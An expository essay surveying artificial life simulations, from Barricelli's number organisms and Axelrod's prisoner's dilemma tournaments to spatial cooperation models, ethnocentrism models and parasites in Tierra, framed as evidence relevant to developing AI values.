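# What artificial life simulations showed about cooperation, parasitism, deception and stagnation, and what that predicts for growing AI values

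## Artificial life and the terms of social evolution

Artificial life is the study of "man-made systems that exhibit behaviors characteristic of ..." as the computer scientist Christopher Langton defines it in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*. Biologists have only one example of life to study, the carbon-based life on Earth. Langton hoped that artificial examples would help to separate what any life must have from what life on Earth happens to have. *Artificial life* (Bedau, 2003) divides the field into soft artificial life, made from software, hard artificial life, made from robots, and wet artificial life, made from biochemicals. Most of what the field has learned about social behavior comes from software.

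An artificial life simulation has a world (such as a grid or a block of computer memory), a population of agents, and rules for what an agent can do, usually including how it reproduces. Bedau describes each agent as acting on information about its own surroundings and directly affecting only those surroundings. The researcher writes these local rules, runs them repeatedly, and watches what the population does. The rules don't specify the population's behavior, so the results can surprise the researcher.

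### From number organisms to learning agents

*The past, present, and future of artificial life* (Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil and colleagues, 2014) dates the first formal model to 1951, when the mathematician John von Neumann described a design on paper for a self-copying pattern in a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state by a fixed rule based on its neighbors' states. The first evolving population ran two years later, on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the historian George Dyson's *Barricelli's Universe*, at 10:38 p.m. on March 3, 1953, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli seeded the computer's five-kilobyte memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of cards.

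Barricelli wanted to know whether mutation and selection are enough to start evolution. His 1954 report, published in English in 2026 as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, concluded that they are not. *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (Barricelli, 1962) explains that a number that copies itself and mutates will never become anything more complex than a number. Barricelli therefore wrote rules under which a number could multiply only in the presence of a different number.

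The world was a row of 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. In each generation, a number *n* moves *n* cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative. If the cell where it lands held a different number *m* in the previous generation, a second copy of *n* appears *m* cells from where *n* started. For example, if cell 10 holds a 4 and cell 14 holds a −3, the 4 moves to cell 14 and a second 4 appears in cell 7, three cells to the left of where the first 4 started. The −3 moves to cell 11. When different numbers land on the same cell, a collision rule either empties the cell or writes a new number there, which is a mutation.

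Strings of numbers that reproduced as a unit soon formed, and so did parasites. The string (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0), in which the zero marks an empty cell, lost its numbers one by one when Barricelli ran it alone. Next to the string (1, −1), it reproduced normally while (1, −1) gradually disappeared. Parasites were a common nuisance because they often ended a run by destroying their hosts and then dying out.

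In other runs, one simple string filled the whole world within a few hundred generations, collisions stopped producing mutations, and nothing changed again. Barricelli called this "organized homogeneity." He got past it by applying different mutation rules in different parts of the row and by swapping segments between parallel worlds every 200 or 500 generations. Evolution then continued for thousands of generations and produced adaptation. In one run, a string from generation 5,000 wiped out a string from generation 1,800 in fewer than 30 generations. But evolution in this run also slowed down after generation 1,800. Barricelli admitted that he did not sufficiently understand why the method had worked, and later attempts failed more often than not unless he reused the same combination of rules.

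Cooperation, parasitism and stagnation all appeared in the first experiments, but the evidence is old and thin. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Barricelli's system in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, and point out that he lacked the computing resources to test his claims rigorously. He also had little influence. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) believe his 1954 paper was the first publication on artificial life experiments, but it appeared in an Italian journal that closed in 1964, and few people knew of it when the field took shape.

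In September 1987, Langton brought some 160 researchers to Los Alamos for the first workshop on artificial life. In the 1990s, researchers built worlds of digital organisms, self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete for processor time and memory. The best known are Tierra (1991) and Avida (1993). Expectations were high, and one early forecast was that a new class of artificial organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), researchers in the field still study similar questions but make more modest predictions. Some biologists were unimpressed from the start. In 1994, John Maynard Smith dismissed part of the work as "fact-free science," and the criticism is partly fair, since a simulation can only prove what follows from its own rules.

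Over the past decade, many shared worlds have instead held learning agents, which are neural networks that change their behavior within a single lifetime, by trial and error, in response to a reward. The newest populations consist of language models. Some researchers now also treat the language model as the organism. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built small models that write out the program and text used to train the next model.

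### Variation, inheritance and selection

Evolution by natural selection requires that agents differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring an agent leaves. Suppose a computer memory holds 1,000 programs. Of these, 990 are type A, which makes two copies of itself before it disappears. The other 10 are type B, a shorter version produced by a copying error, which works faster and makes three copies. After each round of copying, the system deletes programs at random until 1,000 remain. The ratio of B to A then grows by half in each generation. Although no rule favors short programs, type B grows from 1 percent of the population to about 37 percent after ten generations and 97 percent after twenty.

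The takeover requires all three conditions. If B's copies were no more likely than A's to be B, B's advantage would vanish with each generation. Hintze's models show how easily one condition can fail. A language model that copies its own weight file makes perfect copies, so it replicates but cannot evolve. Hintze's simplest text-writing replicator did make errors. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of its 20 offspring were exact copies and the rest were mutants. But every mutation was fatal, because almost any change broke the code. A harmless mutation appeared only after Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but never executes. All 20 of that mutant's children inherited the mutation.

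Fitness is the number of descendants a type leaves. Hintze counts only viable offspring, since an offspring that cannot reproduce adds nothing to the line. In the example of types A and B, fitness is built in, because it depends only on surviving and copying in that world. In many other simulations, the experimenter assigns it. Bedau gives the example of a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on evolution, that looks for the shortest route between two cities. A formula scores each candidate route, and the program, rather than the routes themselves, makes the copies, replacing low scorers with altered versions of high scorers.

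Barricelli used both kinds. In his first worlds, a string spread if the rules happened to multiply it. Later, as Ashford and colleagues recount, he had two strings competing for the same location play a game called TacTix, with their numbers encoding the moves, and only the winner reproduced. The strings played better over the generations. Either kind can produce something the experimenter didn't want, because built-in fitness favors whatever copies well and an assigned score favors whatever scores well.

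### When helping spreads

Selection of this kind seems to leave little room for helping others. The prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who choose at the same time, puts the difficulty in its smallest form. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the usual payoffs are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for defecting | 5 | 1 |

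Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore always the better choice for each player, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

Suppose payoffs stand for offspring and agents meet at random for a single game. In a population that is half cooperators, a cooperator averages 1.5 and a defector 3. Defectors also do better at every other mixture, so selection removes the cooperators, even though the average payoff falls as they disappear.

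The calculation depends on agents meeting at random. If cooperators meet mostly cooperators, they collect the 3s and leave the defectors to each other. Relatedness, written *r*, measures this. It is how much more alike genetically two interacting agents are than two drawn at random from the population. Clones have a relatedness of 1, full siblings in most animals 0.5, and strangers 0. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how it enters the balance. Costly helping spreads when

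*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Take an act that costs the helper 2 and gives the recipient 3. Between clones, *rb* is 3, which exceeds 2, and the helping spreads. Between siblings it is 1.5, and the helping dies out. If the cost falls to 1, siblings pass the test as well. Between strangers *rb* is 0 whatever the benefit, so no costly help can spread by this route. In this simple form the rule assumes that costs and benefits add up; where they depend on what others do, *b* and *c* have to be averages over the population.

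Relatedness in Hamilton's sense can arise without a family tree. A program whose copies land in neighboring cells is surrounded by relatives, and an experimenter can produce the same effect by sorting agents into groups. Groups also raise the question of the level of selection, which is whether single agents or whole groups succeed or fail at reproducing.

In a simple example, twenty agents are split into two groups of ten, and each agent leaves two offspring by default. A helper leaves one fewer but adds five to a pool that all ten members of its group share equally. The first group has eight helpers, so the pool gives each member four more offspring, and helpers leave five while the others leave six. The second group has two helpers, so the pool gives each member one more, and helpers leave two while the others leave three. Helpers do worse than their neighbors in both groups, so their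 share falls from 80 to 77 percent in the first and from 20 to 14 percent in the second. But their share of all agents rises from 50 to 55 percent, because the first group leaves 52 offspring and the second only 28.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average helper lives in a group that is 68 percent helpers (counting itself, since it draws on the pool too), and the average non-helper lives in one that is 32 percent helpers. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness, *r*. With a benefit, *b*, of 5 and a cost of 1, *rb* is 1.8, which exceeds the cost by 0.8. This equals the difference in offspring between the average helper (4.4) and the average non-helper (3.6).

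The gain is temporary if the groups stay as they are, because non-helpers continue to increase their share of each group. It lasts if the groups keep re-forming in a way that puts helpers back together. An experimenter can also breed only from the more productive group, which moves selection from the agent to the group.

### Words for effects

Researchers describe these behaviors with words normally used for people, and they define those words by effects. Cooperation is behavior that benefits another agent. It is hard to explain only when it leaves the helper worse off. A parasite, such as Barricelli's six-cell string, harms another organism by using its code, energy or resources to reproduce. A cheater takes the benefits of a cooperative arrangement without contributing to it, like the non-helpers who draw on the pool. A deceptive signal misleads receivers to the sender's advantage. For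 example, if a light normally marks food, an agent that lights up elsewhere is signaling deceptively if it gets more food because others go to the wrong place.

None of these words implies a motive. The string (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0) has no intentions toward its host, and an agent can send a deceptive signal without any belief about what the receiver will do. Barricelli warned in 1962 that he had borrowed biological terms because they were easy to remember, and that in his experiments they stood for mathematical concepts that were never identical to the biological ones. This caution is even more important for "deception" and "cheating," because people ordinarily use them as accusations.

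### The evidence and its uses

In a developmental approach to AI values, an AI system would acquire its values by evolving, learning or being raised among others, rather than from a written specification or human ratings alone. Alan Turing suggested something similar in 1950, when he proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. Artificial life is relevant to this approach because its researchers have spent seventy years putting agents into shared worlds and recording which kinds of behavior became established.

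Their evidence is of seven kinds, and they differ in what they can establish.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game models | Pit fixed strategies against each other in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Which conditions are enough for cooperation to spread, often with a proof | The modeler decides which strategies are possible |
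| Open runs | Release self-copying programs with no set task | What can arise without anyone asking for it | Each run is a single history |
| Controlled experiments | Start many populations alike and change one factor | What causes what inside that world | The cause may work differently elsewhere |
| Case reports | Describe organisms that met a test in an unintended way | That such things happen | No count of the cases in which they did not |
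| Long-run measurement | Track new adaptations over very long runs | Whether evolution stagnates | The answer depends on the measure |
| Learning agents | Reward neural networks for results in a shared world | Whether the patterns appear without genetic inheritance | The experimenter chooses the reward |
| Language-model populations | Let models trained on human text deal with each other | How systems close to those in use behave in groups | The behavior may come from the text and not from the group |

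## Repeated games and spatial models

When strangers meet at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, selection removes the cooperators. Researchers have used game models to find out how small a change would let cooperators survive. Each model has a list of strategies and a table of payoffs, and the strategies that score well leave more copies. Most of this work either has the same players meet again, so that they can react to what happened before, or keeps the players in one place, where they meet only their neighbors.

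### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play many rounds and can base each move on the earlier ones. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen programs entered, and each played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The highest average score went to tit for tat, which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's move from the previous round.

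Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs. Games in the first had always lasted 200 rounds, so a program could defect in the last round without retaliation. In the second, the entrants didn't know how long a game would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited five properties: it never defects first, it answers a defection at once, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple. *Evolutionary games on graphs* adds that tit for tat is easy to identify and that the best reply to it is to cooperate always. Tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it can't outscore one in any single match, and it won the tournaments through matches in which both players did well.

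The tournaments kept losing programs in until the end, whereas evolution would remove them. Axelrod therefore used the scores from the second tournament to simulate further generations, in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mix. The weakest programs disappeared first, followed by the programs that had exploited them. Paul Harrington's entry, which had come eighth, was the only one in the top fifteen that was ever the first to defect. It spread for a while, then declined as the programs it exploited disappeared. After 1,000 generations, tit for tat had the largest share.

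In 1987 Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies. Each of 20 candidates was a string of 70 genes, which specified a move for every possible course of the last three rounds. The algorithm scored the candidates against eight representative entries from the second tournament. After 50 generations, most of the 40 runs had evolved strategies close to tit for tat. But in 11 runs, the typical strategy scored substantially better than tit for tat. It defected at the start, used the replies to identify an opponent it could exploit, and then cooperated with most of the others. Exploitation continued to score well because the eight opponents never changed or died out.

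Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, and some entries used random numbers, so luck could have affected the ranking. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code of all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63.2 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original ranking, won 31.4 percent, so Axelrod might well have got a different winner from another run. Borufsen's program mostly behaves like tit for tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems to be moving at random or mostly defecting, and if so it switches to defection. The entry that originally came second fell to twelfth after the researchers fixed a programming error. They couldn't tell whether the error had affected the 1980 results.

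The choice of opponents mattered more than luck. People who entered the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves. Tit for tat is hard to beat in such a field. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies, trying every combination of 209 candidates, it still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added. When all 272 strategies competed together, those trained with evolutionary algorithms and similar search methods took most of the top places. They cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

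Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the kinds of tournament. The successful strategies were a little envious, often complicated, and adjusted to how much the other players cooperated. Axelrod's advice to be simple and free of envy therefore held for the tournaments he ran but doesn't carry over to every population. Results from newer experiments in which language models play these games may not carry over either, since they also depend on who else is playing.

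### How a few cooperators can invade

Tit for tat meets few copies of itself until it becomes common. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, for an average total of 30. Two constant defectors each earn 1 per round, for an average total of 10. When tit for tat meets a constant defector, it earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14.

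| | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat scores | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection scores | 14 | 10 |

A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 while they earn 10, and it dies out. Now suppose that a small cluster arrives, whose members have a share *p* of their meetings with each other. They do better than the defectors if

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

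which works out to *p* > 1/21, or just under 5 percent. (The cluster has to be so small that the defectors hardly ever meet it and go on earning 10.) If players met only once, cooperators in a cluster would earn 3*p* against the defectors' 1 and would need a third of their meetings to be internal. Meeting one's own kind does the same work here as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule, which researchers later tested on evolving robots. Repetition lowers the amount needed.

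Without clustering, tit for tat spreads only after it reaches one seventeenth of the population, about 6 percent, by chance. Once it has taken over, a lone defector earns 14 while everyone else earns 30. But a population of constant defectors can also keep out a lone tit-for-tat player. García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that both strategies are equilibria, so the theory alone doesn't select the cooperative one.

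Tit for tat also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. Players who always cooperate earn 30 in a population of tit for tat, the same as everyone else, so selection doesn't remove them and their number can drift upward. A constant defector earns 50 from each of them. Once these cooperators exceed four ninths of the population, a defector averages more than 30 and can invade. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no fixed rule of play is safe from every combination of invaders in the repeated game.

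### Mistakes, memory and mass extinctions

In the example above, players always make the move they intend. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back, and they take turns earning 5 and 0. Each player's average falls from 3 to 2.5. Another mistake can restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. Over a very long game, however rare the mistakes are, all four combinations of moves occur equally often and each player averages 2.25, the same as if both had chosen their moves by coin toss.

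Knight and colleagues measured the damage mistakes did among the programs in Axelrod's tournament by reversing 1 percent of all moves. Average cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program now placed tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have programmed a way to handle mistakes if the rules had included them.

In *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics* (1991), the physicist Kristian Lindgren simulated players who sometimes made mistakes, and let strategies for dealing with those mistakes evolve. The population had a fixed size, and in each generation every strategy played the repeated game against every other. Strategies that scored well made copies of themselves. The economist W. Brian Arthur explains in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications* that Lindgren changed the usual tournament by having players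 occasionally make the wrong move and by allowing mutations to lengthen a strategy's memory.

Lindgren wrote each strategy as a list of replies. The shortest lists had two entries, one for each move the opponent could have made last. Lists that also took account of the player's own last move had four entries, and each further move doubled the length. A mutation could duplicate the whole list, which lengthened the memory without at first changing the behavior. Later mutations could then change one of the copies. The modeler therefore no longer had to write down every possible strategy in advance, although each strategy was still a list of replies in the same game.

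For long stretches, a few strategies coexisted and little changed. Then a mutant, often one with a longer memory, destabilized the population, and most of the established strategies soon died out. Nothing outside the population caused these mass extinctions. Thousands of generations with little change therefore did not prove that evolution had finished.

The strategies that dominated at the end of Lindgren's longer runs based each move on both players' last two moves. After a mistaken defection, both players defected for two rounds and then went back to cooperating. The second round of mutual defection makes deliberate defection unprofitable. A player who defects once earns 5, then 1 in the first round of mutual defection, for a total of 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation would have earned. After the second round the total is 7, while three rounds of cooperation would have earned 9.

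Evolution doesn't always produce such strategies. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) gave each player genes that set its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome. Whether the population ended up cooperating or defecting depended on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones, and memory. An experimenter might choose these settings for convenience, without considering their effect on cooperation.

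### Extortion and its limits

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a simple strategy can control an opponent's score in the repeated game, which most researchers had assumed was impossible in the thirty years since Axelrod's tournaments. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarizes their result, a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the opponent does. These strategies are called "zero-determinant", after a step in the proof.

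An extortionate strategy uses this power to claim most of the gains from cooperation. Let *s* be its average payoff per round and *t* the opponent's. Since mutual defection pays 1, each player's gain over mutual defection is the payoff minus 1. A strategy with an extortion factor of three enforces

*s* − 1 = 3(*t* − 1).

One way to extort an opponent is to cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and never after both defected. An opponent who always cooperates then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The opponent can't do better, because anything that raises its own gain raises the extortioner's by three times as much. If it never cooperates, it gets 1. An opponent that learns from its own payoffs will therefore tend to cooperate.

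In an evolving population, extortioners also meet each other. Each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so both earn 1. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also earn 1 each, because tit for tat ends a long game with the same average as its opponent. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other. Even unconditional cooperators can survive, because they earn 1.91 from an extortioner, more than another extortioner would. In a population of just these two types, the extortioners stop spreading when they make up four ninths. *The Art of War*, which extends the analysis to strategies with longer memories, likewise treats a strategy's performance against itself as crucial.

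Adami and Hintze (2012) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* that generous members of the same class do much better. When cooperation is incomplete, a generous strategy takes the larger part of any loss, so it might get 2 when its opponent gets 2.5. Evolving populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near such strategies. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to the field from Axelrod's tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit for tat fourth.

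Extortioners can still hold their ground in very small populations, where outscoring one's partner counts for more, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012). They also do well when two separate populations play against each other and the extortioners' population evolves more slowly, since the faster one adapts by giving in. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar effect in experiments where volunteers played against fixed computer strategies. Extortion became more profitable when the game was long or the volunteers knew what they were facing, although some volunteers never became more cooperative.

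Adami and Hintze found another exception. If extortioners can recognize each other, they can avoid the bad outcome among themselves and still exploit everyone else. Strategies can recognize each other by their moves alone, without a visible mark. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies to do well in evolving populations and compared them with others in a set of 164. Some of the trained strategies had developed "handshakes," opening sequences of moves that identified a copy of the same strategy. These strategies were the best at resisting invaders. Handshakes were not a goal of the training, and the cooperation they produce excludes any strategy that doesn't play the sequence.

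### Neighbors on a grid

Tit for tat needs a memory and repeated meetings with the same partner. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperation can survive without memory if players stay in fixed positions. They filled a square grid with players who either always cooperated or always defected. In each generation, every player played one game with each of its eight neighbors and one with itself. Two cooperators playing each other earned 1 each, a defector earned *T* against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. Each player then adopted the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors.

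The outcome depends on the shape of the border between the two types. Along a straight border, a cooperator touches five other cooperators and scores 6, counting the game it plays against itself. A defector across the border touches three cooperators and scores 3*T*, so cooperators advance if *T* is below 2. At the corner of a square block of defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and scores 5*T*. The best any cooperator can score is 9, so defectors advance at corners if *T* is above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, the pattern never settles, because cooperators gain ground along straight edges while defectors gain it at corners. Nowak and May found that, from random starting positions, the share of cooperators usually fluctuated around 32 percent.

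In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that all the cells in this world change at the same instant, whereas real organisms reproduce at different times. When they repeated one of the simulations but updated the cells one after another, defectors took over the whole grid. They argued that the lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors was a product of the simultaneous updating.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with simulations that updated one cell at a time and made the contest for each cell partly random. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted for many values of *T*. Huberman and Glance had tested a value between 1.8 and 2, where the balance is especially delicate. The general claim that a fixed position can protect cooperators still held, but the shifting patterns near *T* = 1.9 did require all cells to update at the same time.

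Later mathematical work confirmed that the order of events can decide the outcome. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues studied large networks in which every player has *k* neighbors and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. If a random player dies and its neighbors compete to fill the gap, cooperation spreads when the benefit of a cooperative act is more than *k* times its cost. If instead a successful player reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbor, cooperation doesn't spread, however large the benefit is relative to the cost. The neighbors a cooperator has helped are then its direct competitors, which cancels the advantage of living among relatives.

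Whether fixed neighbors on a grid promote cooperation also depends on the game. Lindgren, in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, in which constant defection is the only equilibrium. Evolution on a grid usually avoided that equilibrium. But in 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that a grid often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

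### Cooperation that stops at the group's edge

A grid protects cooperators by surrounding them with other cooperators. In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Axelrod asked what happens when agents can also tell groups apart. Their agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrapped around, and each carried one of four visible tags. An agent inherited its tag, a rule for whether to help neighbors with the same tag, and a rule for whether to help neighbors with a different tag. "Ethnocentric" agents helped only neighbors who shared their tag.

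In each round, an agent with random traits arrived at an empty cell. Every agent began the round with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowered the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raised the neighbor's by 3. Offspring went into empty neighboring cells, and each inherited trait had a 0.5 percent chance of mutating. Then 10 percent of agents died. After 2,000 rounds, about 75 percent of the agents were ethnocentric. Another 15 percent helped everyone, 8 percent helped no one, and 2 percent helped only agents of other colors. Doubling or halving the main settings made little difference.

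For about the first 300 rounds, agents who helped everyone competed well. Then the grid filled up and clusters of different colors came into contact. Along these borders, ethnocentric agents received help from generous neighbors of another color without returning it.

Agents can cooperate without tags or favoritism toward their own group. With the ethnocentric strategy ruled out, agents who help everyone make up 84 percent of the population. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups altogether and got more cooperation than with them. Most of the cooperation comes from placing agents on a grid beside their offspring, which raises the share of untagged agents who cooperate to 80 percent, from about 12 percent when they meet at random.

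The tags work mainly as markers of kinship. By Hamilton's rule, helping at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 spreads if relatedness exceeds one third. On the grid, about 75 percent of contacts are between descendants of the same immigrant, and a neighbor with the same tag is such a relative 89 percent of the time. If agents can recognize common descent directly, those that help only relatives grow to 76 percent of the population, and ethnocentric agents are left with 16 percent. If tags mutate in 30 percent of births, they no longer indicate descent reliably, and agents that help everyone overtake the ethnocentric ones. The model is therefore better evidence about helping relatives than about human prejudice, in which people favor some strangers over others.

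Ethnocentric agents also lose their advantage when the population moves around. *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) added memory and movement to the model. Some agents treated a neighbor according to its group, and others reacted only to what that neighbor had done before. After 30,000 rounds without movement, group-minded agents made up 75 percent of the population, and most of them helped their own group and refused outsiders. When more than 2 percent of agents moved to a random empty cell in each round, about 80 percent of the population reacted to individuals, and most of these played tit for tat. Movement broke up the clusters, so a tag no longer indicated how an agent would behave. But when more than 10 percent moved per round, most agents defected.

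Group bias can arise without a spatial grid if agents act on reputations. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, agents inherit a degree of prejudice that affects how they judge outsiders. Groups are defined by shared prejudice, which natural selection can sustain.

In all these models, agents help outsiders less but don't fight them. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles added fighting in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Two inherited traits determined whether their agents helped their own group at a loss to themselves and whether they were hostile or tolerant toward other groups. Hostile agents gave up the gains from peaceful exchange with outsiders. They also made war more likely, and agents who were both altruistic and hostile did the fighting. A group with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' offspring replaced some of the losers.

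Altruism and hostility to outsiders were each a disadvantage alone. Altruists made sacrifices to provide benefits that everyone in their group shared, and hostile agents lost trade. Together the traits could spread, because hostility caused wars that altruists helped to win. Most of the time, the simulated populations were either mostly selfish and tolerant, with peaceful trade between groups, or mostly altruistic and hostile, with frequent wars. Populations of tolerant altruists didn't last.

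The link between altruism and hostility depends on where the conflict comes from. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* builds conflict between groups into the model's rules. The group whose members contribute more is more likely to win, and is certain to win if the average contributions differ by more than 0.1. Cooperation within groups can therefore benefit from group competition without agents inheriting any hostility. In Choi and Bowles's model, wars happen only if there are hostile agents, so selection for altruism also favors hostility.

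## Self-replicating programs: parasites, cheaters and restraint

In game models, the simulation makes the copies, and a strategy only determines how well its owner scores. A digital organism copies itself by running its own code, so a mutation can change how it reproduces, and it may begin to reproduce by using other organisms. The best-known example comes from Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991).

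### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a program that occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor. Processor time serves as energy, and the organisms take short turns running. Ray could set the length of the turns to favor small organisms, large ones or neither. He studied interactions between organisms mainly in runs that favored small ones, which have less code to copy.

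Ray wrote the first organism by hand and gave it only the ability to copy itself. According to Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, this ancestor has 80 instructions. It locates its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves an empty block of memory of that length. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, then divides, which gives the offspring its own processor. The first copy takes 839 steps.

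The ancestor locates parts of its own code by matching patterns. Tierra has two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1, and the ancestor uses groups of four as labels. The label 1111 marks its beginning, 1110 marks its end, and 1100 marks the start of its copy procedure. A jump instruction is followed by its target label with the 0s and 1s swapped, such as 0011 for the copy procedure. The system then sends the processor to the nearest match in either direction, within a limit usually set at 200 to 400 instructions.

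After about 400,000 instructions, the ancestor has about 375 descendants, which fill 80 percent of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper removes organisms from the top of a queue. Newborns enter at the bottom, so the risk of death rises with age, and organisms whose code produces errors move up faster. Tierra also flips random bits in memory and in new copies, and occasionally carries out an instruction wrongly.

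Only the organism that owns a block of memory can write to it, but other organisms can read and run the code in it.

### The arms race

Flipping a single bit can produce the first parasite. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the label 1100, and flipping one bit in it turns the label into 1110, which marks the end of the organism. An organism with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45. Its offspring lacks the copy procedure, so it can't reproduce alone. But if the offspring's search for the label 1100 finds one in a neighbor, its processor runs the neighbor's copy procedure, which copies the parasite.

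Ray (1996) reports in *parasites* that these parasites reproduced almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. A parasite uses its own processor time, so it harms the host only by competing for memory. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copy procedure to reproduce. Their failed searches count as errors, and the reaper removes these parasites. The hosts then recover, so the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

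Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted the parasites. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, and it reproduced a little before it disappeared. The same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. In freely evolving runs, 79-instruction organisms dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the hosts' resistance. Ray tested 15 types of this length against a resistant host, and only one could persist. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven of unknown origin.

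Other organisms, which Ray called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. One had 80 instructions and differed from the ancestor in 19. When a parasite's processor finishes running the ancestor's copy procedure, it returns to the parasite's code. After a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, it continues into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead. The loop measures the hyper-parasite and stores its location and length in the parasite's processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

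Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions then took over. They could copy themselves only next to a similar organism, because the label they jumped to when starting the next copy was at their end instead of their beginning. If a similar organism lay just before one of them in memory, the jump landed in that neighbor's last instructions, and the processor ran on from there into the beginning of the organism that had jumped.

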